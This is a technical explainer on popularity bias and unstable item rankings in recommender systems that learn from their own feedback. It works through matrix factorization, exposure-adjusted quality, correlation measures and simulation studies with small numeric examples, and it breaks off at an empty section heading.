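# Popularity bias and unstable item rankings in recommenders retrained on their own feedback

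## How a recommender comes to learn from its own recommendations

A recommender system is software that picks a short list of items for a particular person from a catalogue too large for anyone to browse. Online shops, streaming services and social networks all use them. Most of these systems decide what to show based on what people previously bought, played, clicked or voted for. But people mostly choose from what they see, and the system decides much of that, so the data it learns from partly reflects its own earlier recommendations.

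An item that got ahead early, perhaps by luck, may stay ahead because the system keeps showing it. With the same catalogue and audience, different items might have become hits. The most popular items may also not be the ones people would choose if every item were shown equally. All of this is hard to measure, partly because "popular", "good" and "unstable" each have several meanings.

### The table of users and items

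*Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) divides recommenders into two families. Content filtering starts from descriptions of the items, such as a film's genre and cast. Collaborative filtering uses only the recorded choices of many users. If Ana and Ben tend to choose the same films, it is sensible to show Ben a film that Ana has chosen and he has not.

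The data fit in a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Here is a tiny invented one, where 1 marks a choice:

| | Heist film | Spy film | Romance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The zeros are ambiguous. Ben's 0 for the spy film could mean that he saw it on offer and passed, or that it never appeared on his screen. Hu, Koren and Volinsky, in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, had the same problem when they built a recommender for television shows, because viewing records contain no reliable sign of dislike. The 1s are imperfect too, since a viewer may be asleep in front of the set. They count every cell but give the zeros less weight. A cell's weight is 1 + αr, where r is how many times the user watched the show and α is a constant they set to 40, so one full viewing weighs 41 and an empty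 cell weighs 1.

Liang, McInerney and colleagues (2015), in *Modeling User Exposure in Recommendation*, keep two tables, one for whether the user saw each item and one for whether the user clicked on it. A click proves that the user saw the item. Without a click, the model has to estimate whether the user saw it, and the estimate depends on how much the user would have liked it. As a simplified yes-or-no example, suppose there is a 50% chance that Ben was shown a spy film, and that he would choose it 80% of the time if he saw it. The probability that he saw it and passed is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability that he never saw it is 0.5, so if he didn't click, the chance that he saw it is only one in six. For a film he would choose 10% of the time, that chance is 47%. So when a film suits the user, the lack of a click is weak evidence that the user rejected it.

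### Matrix factorization on three users and three films

Matrix factorization replaces the big table with two smaller ones, one holding a few numbers for each user and the other a few for each item. To predict a cell, the system multiplies the user's numbers by the item's numbers, pair by pair, and adds up the results. Training usually starts from random numbers. The system goes through the cells, compares each prediction with the recorded value, and adjusts the user's and the item's numbers slightly to reduce the error. It aims to minimize the sum of squared errors, usually plus a penalty on large numbers that keeps the model from fitting chance patterns in the data.

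With two numbers apiece and no penalty, the best fit to the table above gives Ana (1.08, 0), Ben (0.67, 0) and Chloe (0, 1). The heist film gets (1.08, 0), the spy film (0.67, 0) and the romance (0, 1). Ben's score for the spy film is then 0.67 × 0.67 + 0 × 0 = 0.45, and the full set of predictions is:

| | Heist film | Spy film | Romance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1.17 | 0.72 | 0 |
| Ben | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0 |
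| Chloe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Two numbers each are too few to reproduce all nine cells. One is used for the romance, which only Chloe chose. The other has to serve both Ana and Ben, so Ana's choice of the spy film also raises Ben's score for it. The method is meant to generalize in this way, and it does so without any information that the first two films are both thrillers.

The predicted 0.45 also depends on how the system treats Ben's empty cell for the spy film, which involves a guess about whether he ever saw it. Here the system counted the cell as a refusal at full weight. If training skips the cell as unknown, the model must predict 1 there to match the other eight cells exactly. If training gives the cell a small weight, the prediction falls between 0.45 and 1.

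At this size the method saves no space, but with a million users, 100,000 items and 50 numbers for each user and each item, it replaces 100 billion cells with 55 million numbers.

### One turn of the loop

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Debias in Recommender System*, describe recommendation as a cycle in which users produce data, a model trains on the data, and the model's recommendations go back to the users. We can follow one turn of this cycle using only Ben's row.

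The system trains on the first table and gets the scores in the second. It then ranks the films Ben hasn't chosen, putting the spy film (0.45) above the romance (0). It has room for one suggestion, so it shows him the spy film. Ben watches it, and the system records a 1 in that cell. Then it retrains, fitting the model again on the enlarged record, either from scratch or from where the last fit ended. Ana's and Ben's rows are now identical, two numbers apiece reproduce the table perfectly, and Ben's score for the romance is still exactly 0.

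That 0 has always represented missing evidence, because Ben never saw the romance, but the model now fits it without error. Nothing in the cycle will correct the score unless Ben finds the film some other way or Chloe's choices begin to overlap with his.

If Ben had ignored the spy film, a system that stores only choices would have recorded nothing. Retraining on the unchanged table would give 0.45 again, and the system would make the same suggestion.

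Real recommendation lists contain more than one item, which adds position bias. People tend to choose items at or near the top, whether or not those items suit them best. According to Chen and colleagues, users may never look further down the list, or they may trust the system and overrate whatever it puts on top. Either way, the choice is recorded as if it reflected only the item's appeal, when it also reflected the item's position.

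### Exposure, popularity and quality

Suppose a site shows one item per visit. Over 1,000 visits, it shows item A 900 times and item B 100 times. Visitors choose A 30% of the times it is shown and B 50% of the times it is shown.

| | Exposure (times shown) | Popularity (times chosen) | Choices per showing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Item A | 900 | 270 | 30% |
| Item B | 100 | 50 | 50% |

Item A is more than five times as popular as item B, but B has higher quality. Quality means how often people would choose an item if the system showed all items equally and without signs of what others chose. If the system showed each item 500 times this way, people would choose A 150 times and B 250 times.

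Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, express the same relationship as a product, where the probability of a click equals the probability of exposure times the item's relevance to the user. For A that is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and for B it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. Dividing by the probability of exposure removes the distortion and, in this example, recovers 300 choices of A and 500 of B per thousand visits. The correction can also make the estimates very noisy, a problem Saito and colleagues analyse. Estimates of an item's quality become less reliable the less often the system shows it, because each choice then changes the corrected figure more: one extra choice of A changes its figure by about 1, while one extra choice of B changes its figure by 10.

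Even the 30% and 50% may be misleading, because a recommender doesn't show items to random people. If it showed B only to the hundred visitors most likely to want it, B's 50% overstates its appeal to everyone else. The other items on the page matter too, since an item can be shown often but mostly beside popular alternatives. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) separates overexposure, where some items simply appear more often, from competition, where an item tends to appear beside popular or unpopular alternatives.

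A popularity table can be lopsided without being wrong. Klimashevskaia, Jannach and colleagues (2024) point out in *A survey on popularity bias in recommender systems* that some products are better or cheaper than others and some films appeal to more people, so nobody should expect equal counts. It matters how much of a popular item's lead comes from appeal and how much from exposure. Trained models tend to recommend popular items more than users' preferences warrant, which adds to the share that comes from exposure.

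How A's lead changes over the next 1,000 visits depends on the rule for showing items. A greedy rule always shows the item with the highest score. If the score is the number of past choices, A gets every visit and 300 more choices. The totals become 570 to 50, and A's share of all choices rises from 84% to 92%. With the same items and visitors, a rule that divides showings in proportion to past choices gives A 844 showings and B 156. The totals then come to about 523 and 128, and A's share begins a slow decline, from 84% to 80% over these visits.

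### Correlation and inequality

Four measures turn "popularity follows quality" and "popularity is unequal" into numbers. One invented set of items serves for all of them:

| Item | Quality (choices per showing) | Popularity (times chosen) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| W | 10% | 10 |
| X | 20% | 20 |
| Y | 30% | 340 |
| Z | 40% | 30 |

The order is nearly right, but the second-best item has run away with 85% of the choices.

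Pearson correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line, on a scale from -1 to 1. Each item has a quality difference (its quality minus the average quality) and a popularity difference (its popularity minus the average popularity). The correlation is the sum over all items of the product of these two differences, divided by the square root of (the sum of squared quality differences × the sum of squared popularity differences). With quality in percentage points, the products sum to 1,900 and the divisor is about 6,205, so the correlation is 0.31.

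Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks. Counting from the lowest, the items' ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4 for quality and 1, 2, 4, 3 for popularity. When there are no ties, the correlation equals 1 - 6D/(n(n² - 1)), where n is the number of items and D is the sum of squared rank differences. Here D is 2, so the correlation is 1 - 12/60 = 0.80.

Kendall correlation compares two rankings, here by quality and by popularity, one pair of items at a time. Four items make six pairs, and the better item is also the more popular one in every pair except Y and Z. The rankings therefore agree on five pairs and disagree on one, and the correlation is the difference divided by the total number of pairs, (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67.

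The same four items give a correlation of 0.31, 0.80 or 0.67, depending on the type used. Pearson is the lowest because it reflects the size of Y's lead, which the rank correlations ignore. A correlation reported without its type is not very informative, especially for popularity, where a few huge counts are normal.

The Gini coefficient measures only how unevenly choices are spread across items. It is the sum of the gaps between every pair of items' counts, divided by the number of items squared times the average count. Here the gaps are 10, 330, 20, 320, 10 and 310, which sum to 1,000, and the divisor is 16 × 100 = 1,600, so the coefficient is 0.625. It would be 0 if all counts were equal. If one item received every choice, it would be 0.75 with four items and 0.995 with 200, so the maximum approaches 1 as the catalogue grows. The coefficient does not depend on which items are popular,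 so it would still be 0.625 if W and Y swapped counts and the worst item had 340 choices.

### Three things that go by the name of instability

A run is one complete history of a system, from its start to the point of measurement. Between-run instability means that the same items end with different popularity in runs that started alike. Burghardt and Lerman (2022), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, use "instability" in this sense, for wide variation in an item's popularity between simulated runs. The feedback loop is essential to this instability because a chance difference in early choices changes what the system shows, which changes later choices.

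Retraining sensitivity is the change in recommendation lists when someone trains the same model twice with a trivial difference and no user reacts in between, so it can occur without a feedback loop. Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, remove, insert or replace a single recorded interaction, hold all the randomness in training fixed, and compare the lists before and after. Gabbolini, D'Amico and colleagues (2021), in *On the instability of embeddings for recommender systems*, instead keep the data fixed and change only the random seed, which sets the numbers that training starts from. They trace the effect to rarely chosen items and users with short histories. Training adjusts the numbers for these items and users so seldom that the random starting values remain in the finished model.

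Tastes also change over time in ordinary ways, and a recommender ought to follow these changes. For instance, a film can come back into fashion because one of its actors appears in a new film (an example from Koren and colleagues). In *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025) train one model on an earlier period and another on both that period and a later one. They define stability as 1 minus the accuracy that the second model loses on the earlier period's test data, and plasticity as the accuracy it gains on the later period's. If accuracy on the earlier data falls from 0.40 to 0.37, stability is 0.97.

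Confusing stability over time with stability between runs leads to mistakes. A chart that hasn't changed in five years is stable over time. But if item A stays on top for five years in one run and item B does in another, the system is highly unstable between runs, and the feedback loop that kept each chart from changing may well be the reason.

### Why one platform's history is not enough

A working platform has only one history, so its records can't show between-run instability, which is the spread of an item's final count across runs. Suppose the records show that a song ended with 340 plays. If the same platform could be run many times, the song might end near 340 every time, or it might do so in one run out of ten and end near 30 in the others. The records fit both possibilities equally well.

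More data from the same platform doesn't help show whether the song succeeded because of its quality. A million users are not a million independent trials when they all choose from lists that the same model produced. Later years aren't independent either, because they inherit the lead built up in earlier years. Comparing the song with similar songs that flopped is suggestive at best, because the songs may differ in quality.

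Retraining a model on a platform's logs with a hundred different random seeds measures how much its recommendations vary between training runs. It can't show how a hundred separate histories would have unfolded, because the new lists would contain items that the real users never saw, and the logs have no record of how users would react to them. Finding out what users would have done next requires running the system again from the start, with simulated users or separate groups of real ones.

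## One training run: how matrix factorization over-recommends popular items

A recommender can favour popular items even before it is retrained on its own feedback. In records of 47,890 users and 26,047 items from Douban, a Chinese review website, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of all recorded choices. When Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained matrix factorization on these records in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, those items filled more than 99.7% of the recommendation slots. The most popular 0.6%, roughly 156 items, filled more than 63%.

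Lin and colleagues measure popularity bias by comparing popular items' share of recommendation slots with their share of past choices. They fit each model to a fixed record, with no retraining and no users responding to the lists, so the excess share of slots must come from the model itself.

Even a perfect model can produce this gap. Suppose every user would choose item A 30% of the times it's shown and item B 20% of the times it's shown. With equal exposure, A gets 60% of the choices, but a perfect model with one slot per user would show everyone A. Any system that ranks items and keeps only the top few turns small leads into big ones. The more serious problem is that users who would prefer something else get the popular items anyway.

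### A table as a sum of layers

Here is a new invented table, with eight recorded choices:

| | Heist film | Spy film | Romance | Musical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chloe | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Dan | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Times chosen | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Dan has chosen only the romance. Chloe is the only other person who chose it, and she also chose the heist film and the musical. The musical looks like the better suggestion for Dan, because Ana and Ben, who have nothing in common with him, chose the heist film too.

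We can write any user-by-item table of numbers as a sum of layers. Each layer has one number per user, one per item and one overall strength, and its entry for a user and item is the product of the three. The strengths are the table's singular values, and the lists of user and item numbers are its singular vectors. By convention, the squares in each list sum to 1, and we order the layers from strongest to weakest. The sum of the first k layers is then the closest copy of the table that any k layers can give.

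This table has three layers, with strengths 2.26, 1.56 and 0.70. In the first layer, the users' numbers are 0.55, 0.55, 0.60 and 0.15, and the films' numbers are 0.76, 0.49, 0.33 and 0.27. The first layer's entry for Chloe and the heist film is therefore 2.26 × 0.60 × 0.76 = 1.03.

Matrix factorization with d numbers per user and per item can represent at most d layers. If it weights every cell equally, doesn't penalize large numbers and finds the best fit, it keeps the d strongest layers and drops the rest.

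### With one layer, everyone gets the same ranking

If each user and each film has a single number, only the first layer survives. The predicted scores are:

| | Heist film | Spy film | Romance | Musical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Ben | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Chloe | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Dan | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

With one number per person and per film, every row is the same four film numbers times a different constant. All four people therefore get the same ranking, which follows popularity, and the system suggests the heist film to Dan. With two numbers each, Dan's scores become 0.17, -0.22, 0.63 and 0.39, and the system suggests the musical after removing the romance, which he has already seen. Adding a third number doesn't help, because the model then copies the table exactly, including Dan's zeros, and has no basis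 for suggesting anything to him.

The first layer follows popularity because an item's popularity is the sum of its column, and the first layer has the most weight in those sums. A layer's weight is its strength times the total of its user numbers. These numbers all have the same sign in the first layer, so they add up, but in the later layers positive and negative numbers largely cancel. Here the first layer's weight is 4.19, while the other two have weights of 0.44 and 0.47, all in absolute value.

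Lin and colleagues use cosine similarity to check the match on real data. It is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of two lists, divided by the square root of (the sum of squares of one list × the sum of squares of the other), and it equals 1 when the lists are proportional. In the small table, the cosine between the first layer's film numbers and the popularity counts is 0.99. They trained matrix factorization and two graph-based models, LightGCN and XSimGCL, which blend each user's numbers with those of the items the user chose. They used film ratings from MovieLens, the Douban data and clicks on the Brazilian news site Globo, with three training objectives, and report cosines consistently above 0.98. But a few huge counts dominate a cosine, so a value this high is weak evidence about the order of rarely chosen items.

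In *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2025) found much the same pattern using a different method. They average the numbers of the most popular items, subtract the average for the least popular ones and call the result the popularity direction. In a LightGCN model trained on MovieLens, how far an item's numbers extend in this direction has a Pearson correlation of 0.99 with its popularity. Constructing the direction this way makes some correlation inevitable, but it doesn't explain why the relationship is almost linear.

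In their explanation, each recorded choice pulls the item's numbers towards those of the user who made it. A popular item gets many pulls from a broad group of users, whose average is close to that of all users, while a niche item gets a few pulls towards its own small audience. Popular items therefore end up with large numbers in a shared direction.

### How much the proof covers

Lin and colleagues also prove that the match must be close when popularity follows a steep power law, in which the g-th most popular item has a count proportional to 1/g^a. Write r for the list of popularity counts, q₁ for the first layer's item numbers and ζ(a) for the sum 1 + 1/2^a + 1/3^a + ... For a above 2,

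cos(r, q₁) ≥ √((2 - ζ(a)) / ζ(2a)).

At a = 3, ζ(3) is about 1.202 and ζ(6) about 1.017, so the cosine is at least √(0.798/1.017) = 0.89. The bound approaches 1 as a grows.

But real catalogues are much less lopsided than this. Under such a power law, the top item's share of all choices is 1/ζ(a), which is 83% at a = 3 and 61% at a = 2. Douban's top item has about 0.7% of all choices.

For milder data Lin and colleagues turn to a more general version of the bound. With S for the square of the first singular value and M for the top item's count, it is

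cos(r, q₁) ≥ S / (M√ζ(2a)) × √(1 - M(ζ(a) - 1)/S).

Lin and colleagues argue that the match should be close because S is far larger than M in practice, about 560,000 against 4,600 on MovieLens. But with those figures and a = 2, the formula gives a cosine of at least 117, which is impossible because a cosine can't exceed 1. So MovieLens can't follow that power law, and the proof doesn't explain the cosines they measured there.

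Lyubinin (2025), in *Popularity Bias Alignment Estimates*, drops the power law altogether. Pure power laws are rare in practice, Lyubinin points out, and for other distributions the match with the first singular vector need not be strong, because popularity may be spread over the first several. One of Lyubinin's bounds needs only the squares of the first two singular values, s₁ and s₂, and the sum of squared item counts divided by the number of users, m. If m is greater than s₂,

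cos²(r, q₁) ≥ s₁(m - s₂) / (m(s₁ - s₂)).

For the four films, m = 18/4 = 4.5, s₁ = 5.09 and s₂ = 2.43, so the cosine must be at least 0.94. The true value is 0.99. The bound gives no guarantee when m is no greater than s₂.

### Why the first layer gets too much weight

The data and the model both contain the popularity layer. It becomes too influential when the model loses the other layers, which hold the differences in taste. Lin and colleagues track this with the first singular value's share, which is its square divided by the sum of the squares of all singular values. In the small table, the share rises from 64% with three layers to 68% with two and 100% with one.

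One cause is having too few numbers per user and item. Engineers limit them to save memory and to avoid copying the data too closely, as the three-number model did with Dan's zeros. On MovieLens, Lin and colleagues found that as they used fewer numbers, the first singular value's share rose and popular items took more of the recommendation slots. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, had already found that reducing popularity bias requires enough of these numbers, or dimensions. On a larger MovieLens dataset, bias was lowest with 512 numbers per user, which wasn't the most accurate setting. On music data, the most accurate setting was also the least biased. So tuning only for accuracy doesn't always produce the least biased model.

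The other cause is the order in which training learns the layers. Training in small steps builds up the strong layers first. Lin and colleagues take a formula for this from earlier work on neural networks. If a layer's final strength is s and its starting strength is σ(0), then after training time t, with very small steps, its strength is

σ(t) = s·e^(2st) / (e^(2st) - 1 + s/σ(0)).

Suppose all three layers of the small table start at 0.01. When the first reaches half its final strength, the second is at 21% of its own and the third at 7%. The first singular value's share is then 92%, compared with 64% at the end. Stopping early therefore produces a model that relies heavily on popularity, even if it has enough numbers to do better. In the MovieLens experiments, the bias was worst at the start of training and then declined, but many of the weaker singular values were still far from their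 final size when training ended. Training for much longer would help, but it would take more computing time and risk overfitting.

Lin and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the fraction of users whose top recommendation is the most popular item. The bound rises as the first singular value becomes more dominant, but it is very loose. For the bound to reach half of Douban's users, the other singular values would have to sum to less than 0.5% of the first. The case for the two causes therefore depends on the experiments.

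Loveland, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Weight Decay in Collaborative Filtering*, found that the penalty on large numbers is another cause. In practice, this penalty shrinks every user's and item's numbers a little at each training step. The data correct an item's numbers only when one of its recorded choices is in that step's batch. This happens more often for popular items, so their numbers stay larger. In models without the penalty, the link between an item's popularity and the size of its numbers nearly disappeared. Strengthening the penalty raised accuracy on popular items and lowered it on unpopular ones.

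If training shifts every user's numbers by the same amount in the popularity direction, the differences between users don't change. Medepalli (2026), in *Between-User Collapse Under Popularity-Biased Feedback*, separates this common shift from any loss of spread between users by subtracting the average user before measuring how far apart users are. With the items' numbers held fixed, the common shift cancels exactly. Medepalli's theory predicts some loss of spread, but on MovieLens, at penalty strengths that a working recommender could use, the loss was small and didn't show up in any measure of the recommendations. Usable models therefore seem to be far from the single shared ranking of the one-layer case. A common shift can still raise popular items' scores for everyone, which is enough to produce popularity bias.

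### Penalizing the largest singular value

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues add a penalty to the training error, equal to a constant β times the square of the largest singular value of the predicted scores. Computing that value directly is slow, so they approximate the first singular vector with the column totals of the scores. This cuts the time for one pass through the MovieLens data from 649 seconds to 0.181, compared with 0.177 for plain matrix factorization.

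The accuracy measure is NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the items a user really chose appear nearer the top of the list. The ordinary test measures how well the model predicts a randomly hidden part of the records. The balanced test samples the hidden choices so that all items appear about equally often. For Yahoo's music service and a coat-shopping dataset called Coat, the test uses ratings people gave to randomly selected items.

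| Data | Test | Matrix factorization | With the penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MovieLens | Ordinary | 0.3572 | 0.3857 |
| MovieLens | Balanced | 0.1490 | 0.1745 |
| Douban | Ordinary | 0.0440 | 0.0456 |
| Douban | Balanced | 0.0116 | 0.0186 |
| Globo | Ordinary | 0.1709 | 0.1682 |
| Globo | Balanced | 0.0028 | 0.0256 |
| Yahoo | Random items | 0.6672 | 0.6792 |
| Coat | Random items | 0.5551 | 0.5871 |

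The balanced test favours almost any method that moves away from popular items, so the large gains there are partly due to the test's design. The ordinary test favours methods that recommend popular items, because its hidden choices come from the same uneven exposure as the rest of the data. The random-item tests come closest to measuring quality. The penalty improves accuracy on them by 1.8% and 5.8%, though one of the datasets, Coat, has only 290 users.

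As β increases, popular items take a smaller share of the slots, while accuracy rises at first and then falls. Lin and colleagues attribute the fall to losing the useful information that popularity carries about an item's appeal, and they aim to remove only the amplification. They don't estimate how much of its lead each item deserves, so β has to be tuned by trial and error. Klimashevskaia and colleagues also see reason to keep some popular items, because they are a reasonable first suggestion for a new user whose tastes the system doesn't know.

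Islam, Faruk and colleagues (2026), in *Debiasing Message Passing to Mitigate Popularity Bias in GNN-based Collaborative Filtering*, object that such penalties don't address a further source of bias in graph-based models. These models repeatedly average numbers between users and the items they chose, and popular items enter far more of the averages because they have more connections. Islam and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of popular items in the averaging. The penalty still helps such models, at least on the balanced test. It raised LightGCN's score on Douban from 0.0117 to 0.0194, compared with 0.0156 for an earlier method that also reweights the averaging.

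Liu and colleagues leave the trained model unchanged and correct each user's numbers afterwards. A popularity correction moves the user along the popularity direction, and a taste correction moves the user towards the average of the chosen items that the model already scores highest for them. On data from the Chinese shopping site Tmall, the average popularity of matrix factorization's top ten recommendations fell by 34%, from 1,473 recorded choices per item to 967. Accuracy, measured by how near the top of the list the first correct item appears, rose from 0.0599 to 0.0677. Without the popularity correction in the final numbers, accuracy was still 0.0672. Without the taste correction, it was 0.0591, slightly below the uncorrected model. Nearly all of the accuracy gain therefore came from a better estimate of each user's taste, rather than from pushing users away from popular items.

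## Many runs of one simulated recommender

Unlike a working platform, a simulation can be rerun from the start. Burghardt and Lerman built one with 200 items and 4,000 simulated users, or agents, whose tastes never change. At each of 200 steps, the system offers every agent one item that is new to them. The agent accepts or declines it, and the system retrains on all the responses so far. Burghardt and Lerman ran the simulation ten times for each setting of the agents' tastes.

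An item's quality, which is known exactly here, is the probability that an agent would choose the item if offered it, averaged over all 4,000 agents. Its popularity is the number of agents who have chosen it so far. The measure of instability between runs is the correlation between the items' popularity in one run and in another, so a low correlation means high instability.

### The teacher holds the true probabilities

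The simulation contains two models. The "teacher" sets each agent's true probability of choosing each item, and the "student" is the recommender, which has to learn those probabilities from the agents' responses. The teacher's table of probabilities is

β + (1 - β)PQᵀ,

where P holds four random numbers for each agent and Q holds four for each item. PQᵀ combines them as in matrix factorization, so an agent with (0.4, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2) and an item with (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.4) give 0.20 + 0.02 + 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.33. With β at 0, this agent takes the item 33% of the time. With β at 0.4, the probability is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.33, or about 60%. So β is a floor: it makes agents readier to accept anything and less choosy between items.

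The published description is slightly inconsistent. In it, the numbers in P and Q are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1/k, with k = 4, and the entries of PQᵀ average 0.25. But numbers in that range average 1/8, so each entry of PQᵀ, a sum of four products, averages 4 × 1/8 × 1/8 = 0.0625. An upper limit of 1/√k, or 1/2, does give 0.25, so the calculations below use that limit.

With β at 0, the items' qualities then average 25% with a standard deviation of 7.2 percentage points, so about two-thirds of the items lie between 18% and 32%. Three-quarters of the variance in an agent's probabilities across items comes from differences in quality that all agents share, and only a quarter comes from that agent's own taste. The agents therefore agree a good deal, which makes them fairly easy to please with a single popularity chart.

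### The student starts with 800 responses

The student is a matrix factorization model with five numbers per agent and per item. That is enough to copy the teacher exactly, because PQᵀ has at most four layers and the constant β adds at most one more. Too few numbers, which made the models of Lin and colleagues lean on popularity, can't be what goes wrong here. (The code also runs a student with two numbers, as a check.)

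The student also has better data than the film service, which recorded nothing when Ben ignored a suggestion. The student's data show which items each agent has declined and which ones the agent has never seen.

But the recommender's first training set has only 800 responses, a random 0.1% of the 800,000 agent-item pairs. That is an average of four per item, though about four of the 200 items have none, and more than 80% of the agents have none. Training has to set 21,000 parameters from these responses, so the first recommendations depend heavily on chance. Each step then adds 4,000 responses, and the responses outnumber the parameters only after the sixth step.

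Burghardt and Lerman compare four rules for choosing what to offer:

- The greedy rule offers each agent the new item with the student's highest predicted probability.
- The epsilon-greedy rule does the same 90% of the time and offers a random new item the other 10%.
- The random rule ignores the student's predictions, although the student still trains on the responses.
- The oracle rule uses the teacher's true probabilities in place of the student's, so it shows how well a recommender with nothing left to learn would do.

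Every rule collects the same number of responses, 4,000 per step. If the student predicts worse under the greedy rule than under the random rule, the responses the greedy rule collected must be less useful.

### How a good item loses its place in the queue

Suppose item A has a quality of 20%, item B has a quality of 35%, and each has four responses in the first training set. For simplicity, let the student's estimate for each item be the share of its responses that were acceptances. The worse item then gets the higher estimate 18% of the time, and the two tie another 28% of the time.

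Say A happens to get two acceptances out of four and B gets none. The student puts A at 50% and B at 0%.

Under the greedy rule, A is one of the first items that all 4,000 agents see, and about 800 of them take it. Retraining lowers the student's estimate for A from 50% to its true 20%, but A keeps those 800 choices.

B's estimate is still 0%. A's estimate was also wrong, but showing A produced the data that corrected it. The 0% estimate keeps the student from showing B, so no new data comes in to correct it. Even after A's estimate has dropped to 20%, the student would offer A, or any other item with an estimate above zero, before B.

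If 120 items look better than B, no agent sees B until step 121. At step 100, A has 800 choices and B has none. In another run, B gets the two lucky acceptances, is recommended early, and has about 1,400 choices by step 100. The catalogue and the agents are the same in both runs, and the difference in outcome comes from four early responses.

The real student is slightly more complicated because it shares information between items. It predicts B's score by multiplying B's numbers with the agent's numbers, so the score can change when the agent's numbers do, even though nobody has seen B. But no new response to B guides that change, so the score may move in the wrong direction.

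### Greedy counts vary from run to run

Burghardt and Lerman report this pattern. When the student chooses what to show and then learns from the result, its errors lead to bad recommendations, and an item's popularity varies widely from run to run. Adding some random recommendations makes popularity more stable and the student more accurate. They compare the rules at step 100, when each agent has seen half the catalogue, using both the correlation between popularity and quality and the correlation between runs.

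Comparing runs makes sense only if they share the same teacher. If each run draws a new teacher, item 7 may be excellent in one run and poor in the next, and the correlation between runs will be about zero under any rule, including the oracle. The code has separate random seeds for the teacher and the initial data, so a user can keep the teacher's tastes fixed and change only the initial data.

It is also hard to judge whether a correlation between popularity and quality is low without knowing what a fair system would score. Agents' choices are partly random, so popularity never follows quality perfectly. Burghardt and Lerman's random rule is the right comparison, and its expected score can be derived from the simulation's design.

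By step 100, the random rule has shown each item to about 2,000 agents. With β at 0, quality has a standard deviation of 0.0722, so differences in quality give the expected counts a standard deviation of 2,000 × 0.0722, or about 144.3 choices. Luck adds noise with a standard deviation of about 20.6 choices, from which agents happened to see the item and what each of them decided. The correlation between popularity and quality is then

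144.3 / √(144.3² + 20.6²) = 0.99.

Two runs share the quality differences but not the luck, so the correlation between them is the square of this, 0.98.

When β is 0.4, the teacher multiplies PQᵀ by 0.6, so every quality difference shrinks by 40%. The two standard deviations become 86.6 and 28.2, and the Pearson correlations fall to 0.95 and 0.90. Spearman correlations would be almost the same, since equal exposure produces no runaway hits.

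The inconsistency in the range of P and Q affects the benchmark. If their values stopped at 1/4, perfectly fair exposure would give a correlation with quality of 0.96 at a β of 0 but only 0.64 at a β of 0.4. Anyone repeating the simulation should resolve the inconsistency before interpreting a middling correlation.

### A larger β makes any system look worse

It is tempting to read a weaker correlation at a larger β as a sign that the feedback loop does more harm when agents are less choosy. Two extreme cases show why this doesn't follow. In one, the system shows every agent the hundred best items. In the other, it draws a hundred items by lot and shows everyone those, so that quality plays no part in exposure. The expected values at step 100, calculated from the teacher's formula, are:

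| What agents have seen | β | Correlation of popularity with quality | Correlation between runs | Gini coefficient | Mean popularity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A random hundred each | 0 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 500 |
| A random hundred each | 0.4 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 1,100 |
| The best hundred | 0 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 617 |
| The best hundred | 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 1,170 |
| The same hundred, drawn by lot | 0 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 500 |
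| The same hundred, drawn by lot | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.52 | 1,100 |

The lottery is equally unfair at both settings, yet its correlation with quality drops from 0.27 to 0.08. The loop is the same, but the items are more alike in quality, so quality explains less of the difference between their counts. Comparing rules at the same β avoids this problem, and that comparison is the one that supports Burghardt and Lerman's conclusion about greedy recommendation.

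The table also shows that a correlation with quality below 0.99 isn't always a fault. A system that correctly identified the hundred best items and showed everyone only those would score 0.87. It would exaggerate the gap between the 100th and 101st items, which are almost equally good, and make no distinction among the hundred items it left out. We can blame the greedy rule's mistakes for a low correlation only if it scores below 0.87.

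The Gini coefficient is even less helpful because it doesn't depend on which items win. It is 0.54 when the best hundred items win and 0.58 when the winners are drawn by lottery. The correlation between runs differs far more, at 1.00 in the first case and 0.07 in the second.

Mean popularity measures how often agents accept what the system offers. The oracle, which offers each agent its own best hundred items, gives the highest possible mean. At a β of 0, that would be about 630, compared with 617 for showing everyone the same best hundred and 500 for random offers. Perfect personalization therefore adds very little in this simulation, and the best possible recommender gets only about a quarter more choices than a random one. At a β of 0.4, it gets about 7% more. Because this range is so narrow, a very unstable rule can still have a respectable mean popularity.

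### Prediction error has a floor

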